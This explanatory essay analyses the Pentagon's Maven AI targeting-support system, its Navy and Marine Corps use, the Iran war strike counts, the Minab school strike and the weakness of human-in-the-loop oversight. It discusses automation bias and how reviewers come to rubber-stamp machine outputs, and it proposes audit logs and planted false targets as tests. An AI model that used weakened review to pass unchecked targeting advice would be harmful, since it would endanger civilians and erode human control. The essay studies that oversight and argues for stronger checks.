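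Maven's language functions have run on Anthropic's Claude model, which the military reportedly used through Maven in the 2026 war with Iran. That year Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over contract limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to move away from Claude within six months. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September the department was close to moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers. A new model can make different mistakes while the screen looks the same, so what users had learned about when to doubt the old one may no longer apply.

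### What the Navy has fielded

The Navy's best-documented use of Maven is a display of ships around the world that includes their readiness and supplies. Project Overmatch, the Navy's programme for connecting its forces, worked on it with Palantir. Chen (2025) reports in *Commercial Tech Partnerships Drive Unprecedented Progress for Project Overmatch and Navy Capability* that the display went from concept to service in eight weeks. A fleet commander could use it to see which destroyers are fit to sail.

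Success with the readiness display is weak evidence of how well Maven would identify unknown contacts. If the display is wrong about one of the Navy's own ships, the crew can correct it, but a foreign crew won't report that its ship is mislabelled.

The maritime operations centres (MOCs), the headquarters that direct fleets, were further behind. In June 2025 Overmatch had only recently asked companies for AI that could combine MOC data and improve the existing decision aids. In February 2026 Vice Admiral Mike Vernazza, commander of Naval Information Forces, said that the Navy would standardise and certify its MOCs by 2027. GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy’s Future Fleet Hinges on Autonomy, Agility* reports that he expected AI to simplify staff tasks so that officers could concentrate on fighting. By April he was promising more from the AI that the Navy still planned to build for the MOCs.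 Taylor (2026), in *U.S. Navy embedding AI into Maritime Operations Centers, admiral says*, quotes him as saying that it would "anticipate adversary actions and recommend optimal courses of action".

Admiral Daryl Caudle, the chief of naval operations and the Navy's most senior officer, said in February that he was "not satisfied with where we are in the AI journey" (FedTech, *WEST 2026*, 2026). The Navy was then still piloting AI tools for decision support and maritime domain awareness (knowing what ships are at sea and what they are doing).

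The Marine Corps, which belongs to the same department, has gone further, adopting Maven for the whole service in September 2025. U.S. Marine Corps' *Closing the Sensor-to-Shooter Gap, One Dynamis Serial at a Time* (2026) describes a March 2026 exercise in which Maven supplied a common tactical picture and target data passed across three networks to a rocket launcher. People supervised the transfer but entered less data by hand than usual. The Marines also cut the time needed to clear the launcher's rockets through shared airspace by up to 80%. They reported a dramatic gain in accuracy but gave no figure. Some gain is plausible, since people make mistakes when they copy coordinates by hand, but they may also notice problems while copying, such as a coordinate in the middle of a town.

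| Capability | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Maven display of ships' readiness and supplies | Fielded by June 2025 | Chen |
| Maven throughout the Marine Corps | Adopted September 2025 | U.S. Marine Corps |
| AI tools for decision support and maritime domain awareness | Pilots in February 2026 | FedTech |
| Standardised and certified MOCs | Planned for 2027 | GovCIO Media & Research |
| AI that predicts an enemy's actions and recommends a response in MOCs | Announced April 2026 | Taylor |

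In July the acting Secretary of the Navy, Hung Cao, signed a data and AI strategy for an "AI-first" fleet. Most of its language is about speed, but its first step could also help with oversight. According to *Navy develops strategy to weaponize data, AI* (Barrett, 2026), ships and aircraft are to keep sensor data that they now discard. An analyst who doubts a track could then check the original sensor reports, if the display links to them.

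### A thousand targets and twenty people

The most quoted claim about Maven is that it helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but gives no earlier count. The number of strikes doesn't show how quickly anyone can assess a new target, because it also depends on how many missiles and aircraft are ready, and staff had worked on the target list before the first launch.

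In the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps reportedly matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the Iraq cell. Even if this overstates the reduction in staff by a factor of ten, the reduction is large. But the result comes from exercises, and the figure of 20 covers only the targeting cell, not the analysts elsewhere who keep the intelligence databases up to date.

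Maven probably saves time. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its imagery.

The speed claims leave out three numbers that would show whether oversight works, one of which is the time people spend reviewing each target. Suppose 20 people check 1,000 targets. At two hours per target, each person would need 100 hours, or more than twelve eight-hour shifts. At ten minutes per target, the team would finish in a little over eight hours. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which relays an investigation by Bloomberg, reports that before the Iran war, Maven reduced work on target lists that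 could once take staff hours to minutes. This did no harm if the time saved came from Cukor's 97%, but if some of it came from the 3%, analysts were giving each target less thought.

Maven's detection accuracy is also poorly documented in public. The best-known figures are from February 2024, when Bloomberg reported the 18th Airborne Corps' estimate that people correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, with Maven falling below 30% in snow. Maven has changed a lot since then, and the figures don't separate tanks it missed from other vehicles it labelled as tanks. The distinction matters because a missed tank leaves a gap on the map, while a bus labelled as a tank might be attacked. No comparable public test seems to exist for ships.

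The Pentagon has not published how often analysts reject Maven's labels or proposed targets. That rate would be hard to interpret alone, because a 1% rejection rate could mean that the software is excellent or that analysts approve proposals with little scrutiny. A better test would be to plant known false targets in the queue during exercises and count how many the analysts reject. If they reject 10 of 50 planted targets, they have missed 80% of them, whatever their overall rejection rate.

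Outsiders may soon know even less, because the Pentagon stopped publishing its weapons testing reports in August (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The department says cuts to its independent testing office will save money, but critics expect costly mistakes.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Death tolls range from 156, according to Amnesty International, to 182, according to Iranian state media, and most of the dead were children. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) and others reported in March that a preliminary US military inquiry had found American forces responsible. The weapon was a Tomahawk, a Navy cruise missile fired from surface ships, according to the legal website Just Security. The intended target was an adjacent naval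 base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

The school and the base had shared a compound in 2013. By 2016 satellite images showed a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Images from 2018 showed painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system separate from the main target database. That database continued to list the site as military, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. Staff reviewed the building again in later years without correcting the entry, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*.

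It is worth separating the kinds of error here, because they have different remedies.

Stale data is the best-supported explanation. CNN and Bloomberg each reported it from their own sources, and both describe an analyst's note that never got to the right database. CNN reported that much of the intelligence behind the war's first targets was more than ten years old. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays reporting that analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first and had not finished the fixed ones. This order makes sense if the worry is that a launcher has moved, but it fails for a building that stays where it is and changes its use.

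There is also strong evidence of human error. The databases carried warnings that some records were old and needed review, but senior commanders approved the strikes anyway for "expediency", according to two of CNN's sources. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, whose job includes mapping schools and homes near targets, looked at the site beforehand. CENTCOM's own team had shrunk from ten people to one, though the command later refilled a few posts.

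No evidence has emerged that Maven mislabelled a building or chose the school by itself. Air Force Times reported that in March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target. The site was already in the database, so image recognition need not have played any part. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

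According to Bloomberg's sources, some CENTCOM staff relied on Maven to flag old or contradictory intelligence, and it did not. This resembles the mistake aboard Gettysburg, where the crew treated the lack of a friendly reply as evidence even though the equipment was failing. The lack of an alert is reassuring only if the software checks for the problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of 1,000 target records are wrong. If a check catches 80% of the wrong records, four remain without an alert. If there is no check, all 20 remain, but staff who believe there is one will act as if only four do.

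The two news accounts are hard to reconcile. CNN reports that the databases displayed warnings, which makes it odd that staff were waiting for Maven to produce them. Perhaps the commanders who went ahead despite the warnings were not the staff who trusted Maven, or perhaps the warnings did not carry over into Maven's display. The published accounts don't settle this. The imagery is also puzzling. The New York Times reported that targeting staff used pictures about seven years old that did not show the school, but commercial pictures from 2018 did show one. Either the staff had older or poorer images than reported, or they had an image of a school and didn't recognise it.

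After the strike, Palantir gave Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags facts that might disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. The addition is sensible, and it weakens the idea that checking the data was entirely outside the software's role. But it could have caught the Minab error only if it had access to the 2019 note or to recent pictures.

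Almost everything known about Maven's part in this comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may prefer to blame software, staff cuts or their superiors. A general from outside CENTCOM handed an official investigation to the command in April, but in July CENTCOM was still letting only a handful of officers see what the interviews had revealed, according to Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The Pentagon had also not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike, and one official said the investigation was meant to replace that review. In mid-October the report was still unpublished, and defence officials planned to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Both houses of Congress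 had draft provisions that would force its release.

Secrecy has a cost for the people using the system. Other units were still planning strikes in Iran and could have used the lessons.

### Does the saved time go to judgement?

Supporters of systems like Maven say that a single picture frees analysts from fetching data and leaves them more time to think. CSIS argues that Maven makes labels quick and easy to check, which speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Kahn (2025) makes a related argument in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*. She writes that AI can take over technical detail while people spend more time on larger choices, such as whether an attack complies with the law of war.

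Kahn thinks safety depends on whether the organisation has tested the system and trained people in when to rely on it, and that putting a person in front of the machine is not enough. Her example is the F/A-18, whose pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the computer is better at it and a manual correction could cause a crash. But catapult launches suit her argument unusually well, because the task is the same each time and everybody sees a failure at once. A headquarters that strikes the wrong building may not find out for days, and it may never find out about a wrong ship label that led to no action.

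Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, is much more hostile to the idea of a human in the loop. He wrote in Military Times in March 2026 that a person whose only task is to approve a machine's actions is a "design failure". He compared this to the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation therapy machine whose faulty software gave six patients overdoses, three of them fatal. The machine stopped so often with meaningless error messages that operators got used to pressing a key to continue, and they did so during real failures too.

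The comparison fits part of what happened before Minab, since commanders reportedly passed over warnings that records were out of date. If hundreds of records carried the same warning, a commander in a hurry would have learned very little from it about any one of them. But Dickerson assumes that a machine makes a proposal and a person simply approves it. At Minab, people seem to have put the site on the list years earlier and kept it there, and the software's role was to speed up work through the list.

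Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, address this problem more directly. They argue that software narrows the options before a person begins to review them, and that it removes "friction", the delays that used to make people stop and think. They propose compulsory human checks at set levels of escalation, outputs that show how the software reached them, and logs that investigators can audit. Compulsory checks can become a formality. The logs seem the most useful of the three proposals because they would supply the missing figures on review time and rejections.

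Some friction, such as waiting for a printout from another terminal, does not improve anyone's judgement. But an analyst who had to open the separate system that stored the 2019 note might have read it. An analyst who relies on a single display would see the note only if the designers had connected that system to the display.

The supporters are probably right that Maven saves time, but in the Iran war that time seems to have been used to strike more targets. Before the war, the order for an overwhelming opening attack shortened the time for finalising targets, and the Pentagon had already cut the staff who would have looked for schools. Nothing in the software prevents a commander from setting a minimum review time for each fixed site and accepting a shorter target list. This rule would have been reasonable at Minab, because the naval base had been in the same place for over a decade and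 a strike on it could probably have waited another hour.

### Rules for weapons and rules for advice

US policy on autonomous weapons barely applies to a system like Maven. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its strictest reviews apply to weapons that can select and engage targets without further human action. A Tomahawk that flies to coordinates chosen by a person does not do this. The Minab strike could therefore have fully complied with the directive, which governs what a weapon does after someone has selected the target and largely does not address how old that person's information was.

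The law of armed conflict covers that earlier step whatever software is involved. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Human Rights Watch argues in *Iran* (2026) that the use of outdated intelligence at Minab showed a failure to take them. The argument looks strong because the site was fixed, had visibly changed and had a warning on its record. It would be weaker if commanders had faced an immediate threat from the base, but no public account describes one.

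Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that in September a UN-backed fact-finding mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. The mission's report is not binding, and the White House dismissed it.

International talks have also concentrated on weapons. States have discussed autonomous weapons for years in a UN group of governmental experts in Geneva. Many want a treaty, while others, including the United States and Russia, have preferred to rely on existing law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called since 2021 for binding rules that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. It treats decision support separately, and holds that such software should help people make the judgements the law requires and not replace them.

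Kahn notes that the Geneva group's draft now refers to automation bias, as does the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. Of these texts, the declaration comes closest to covering Maven, because it applies to military AI in general and asks states to train users to understand a system's limits. It is voluntary and sets no minimum review time and no limit on error rates or the age of a target record.
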